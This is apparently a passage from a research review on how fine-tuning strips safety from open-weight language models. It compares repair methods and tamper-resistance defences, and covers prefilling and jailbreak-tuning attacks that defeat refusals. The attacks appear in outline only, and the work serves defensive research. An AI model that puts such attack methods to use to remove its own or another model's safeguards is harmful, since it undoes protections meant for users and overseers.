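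Computing the full curvature of a large model is infeasible, so the method works only on the weights added by LoRA and estimates their curvature from how the gradient changes between steps. Three rounds of repair are enough, and each takes about seven minutes.

After one pass of LoRA fine-tuning on Dolly, the repair reduced harmful responses from 25.5% to 3.0% for Llama-3.1-8B, from 24.7% to 1.5% for Qwen2.5-7B and from 21.4% to 0% for Llama-2-7B. The repair was less complete when fine-tuning had changed all the weights. Harmful responses then fell from 42.0% to 10.5% for Llama-3.1-8B and from 52.0% to 22.5% for Llama-2-7B.

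In a preprint, Bach, Nguyen-Tang and colleagues (2025) argue that the repair works because fine-tuning leaves the loss landscape for harmful content almost unchanged. For Llama-3.1-8B, the losses on 330 harmful instructions before and after LoRA fine-tuning had a correlation of 0.995. The correlations were weaker for a Mistral model (0.771) and Gemma 2 (0.799).

Such a correlation mostly shows that the same texts remain easy or hard to predict, and doesn't measure whether the model still refuses. Llama's harmful responses rose from 1.4% to 25.5% during the fine-tuning that left the correlation at 0.995, so a model can become much less safe while its loss pattern barely changes.

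The comparison with simpler methods is more useful, because they used the same data and similar limits on the size of the update. Gradient ascent on harmful text left 24.5% of responses harmful, and three versions of GradDiff, which also tries to keep the task loss low, left between 22.0% and 27.0%. Curvature seems to matter, since the harmful data alone didn't restore refusals. But the simpler methods badly damaged the model, and two of them lowered accuracy on a four-choice science test below the 25% expected from guessing. Better-tuned versions might have worked better. The paper's tables are also inconsistent in places, listing the repaired Llama model's harmful response rate as both 3.0% and 5.5% at what appear to be the same settings.

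The experiments also don't compare the repair with ordinary safety training. The repair uses 50 harmful examples for its gradient and another 256 to estimate curvature. Guo and colleagues reduced the attack success rate to zero with ten safety examples, although their models had lost their refusals in a different way. Training on a few hundred plain refusals might therefore work as well as the curvature-based repair.

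The repaired Qwen model scores 56.1 on VISAGE, compared with 21.1 for the fine-tuned model and 32.1 for the best alternative. Part of this gain is automatic, because VISAGE mainly measures depth and the repair had already cut harmful responses at the centre of the safe region. Like other results from random directions, the score is also weak evidence of how the model would respond to renewed fine-tuning.

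Bach and colleagues tested one attack that doesn't change the weights, in which they supplied the first four tokens of a compliant answer and let Llama-3.1-8B continue. The attack succeeded 47.4% of the time on the original model, 78.4% on the fine-tuned one and 63.0% on the repaired one. The repair brought back many refusals, but they still depended heavily on the opening words. To find out whether restored safety is harder to undo, researchers would have to fine-tune the repaired model again and count the updates until its safety fails.

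### Attackers who can change the settings

A defence for open weights must withstand an attacker who chooses the data, learning rate and number of steps. In TamperBench, Hossain and colleagues tried 40 combinations of settings for each attack on each model. Five of the models were versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct with a defence built in.

TAR comes closest to reshaping the landscape. It simulates harmful fine-tuning during training and adjusts the weights so that the loss on harmful answers stays high afterwards. The other four methods work mainly on the model's internal activity. LAT trains the model to withstand deliberate disturbances to it, and ReFAT simulates an attack that removes the refusal signal. Circuit breakers and the related method CRL disrupt the activity that leads to harmful answers.

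The researchers used weights released by each defence's developers, so mistakes in reproducing the training can't explain the results. All five defended models still failed under attack, as the undefended ones did, with harmful compliance above 0.74. The most damaging attack was usually jailbreak-tuning, which combines harmful training examples with tricks used in jailbreak prompts.

This is strong evidence that the defences don't prevent a determined attacker from removing safety, but weaker evidence about how much training the attacker needs. The score is the worst result from nine attacks, including one that disturbs the model's internal activity without changing its weights. A defence that made fine-tuning attacks take ten times as many steps could therefore get the same score as one that didn't slow them at all.

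Other evaluations suggest that any delay is much shorter than developers report. Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues, which found that papers on new defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps. In tests by outside researchers, the best defences lasted only several hundred steps. This is probably because developers test too few attacks. TAR, for example, can simulate only a limited set of attacks during training, and an attack with a different learning rate or dataset may move the weights out of the safe region by another route.

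These failures don't refute the geometric explanation, because the defences may not have moved the nearest edge of the safe region. A stronger test would first confirm that a defence had increased the shortest known distance to a competent harmful model, then measure whether new attacks needed more training. If the distance doubled and attacks still succeeded after the same number of similar-sized updates as before, distance would be a poor explanation of fragility.

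### Removing the knowledge

Filtering training data changes what an attacker can recover. O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on text about biological threats. These models had never learned much of the knowledge that a model would otherwise have to withhold by refusing.

To judge how demanding this test was, they compared it with earlier published attacks on language models with more than a billion weights. Their attack used more distinct examples, more steps and more training examples in total than any of the others. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models, data and batch sizes. Still, this attack was much larger than the attacks on refusals. A hundred harmful examples with 200-token answers contain 20,000 tokens, while the attack on the filtered models used about 300 million, or 15,000 times as many.

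The simplest explanation for this resistance is that fine-tuning had to teach the model the subject. Filtering probably moves the nearest competent harmful model further away in weight space, even if no barrier lies in between. Neither extra safety data nor a penalty on weight changes can explain the resistance, because the attacker was free to move the weights.

Filtering protects only against harms that require knowledge the developer can remove. A model can write a threatening message or a fraudulent email using the same language skills that make it useful, and filtering out the text that teaches those skills would ruin the model. The developer still has to rely on the model refusing such requests, and a short fine-tuning run can remove those refusals.
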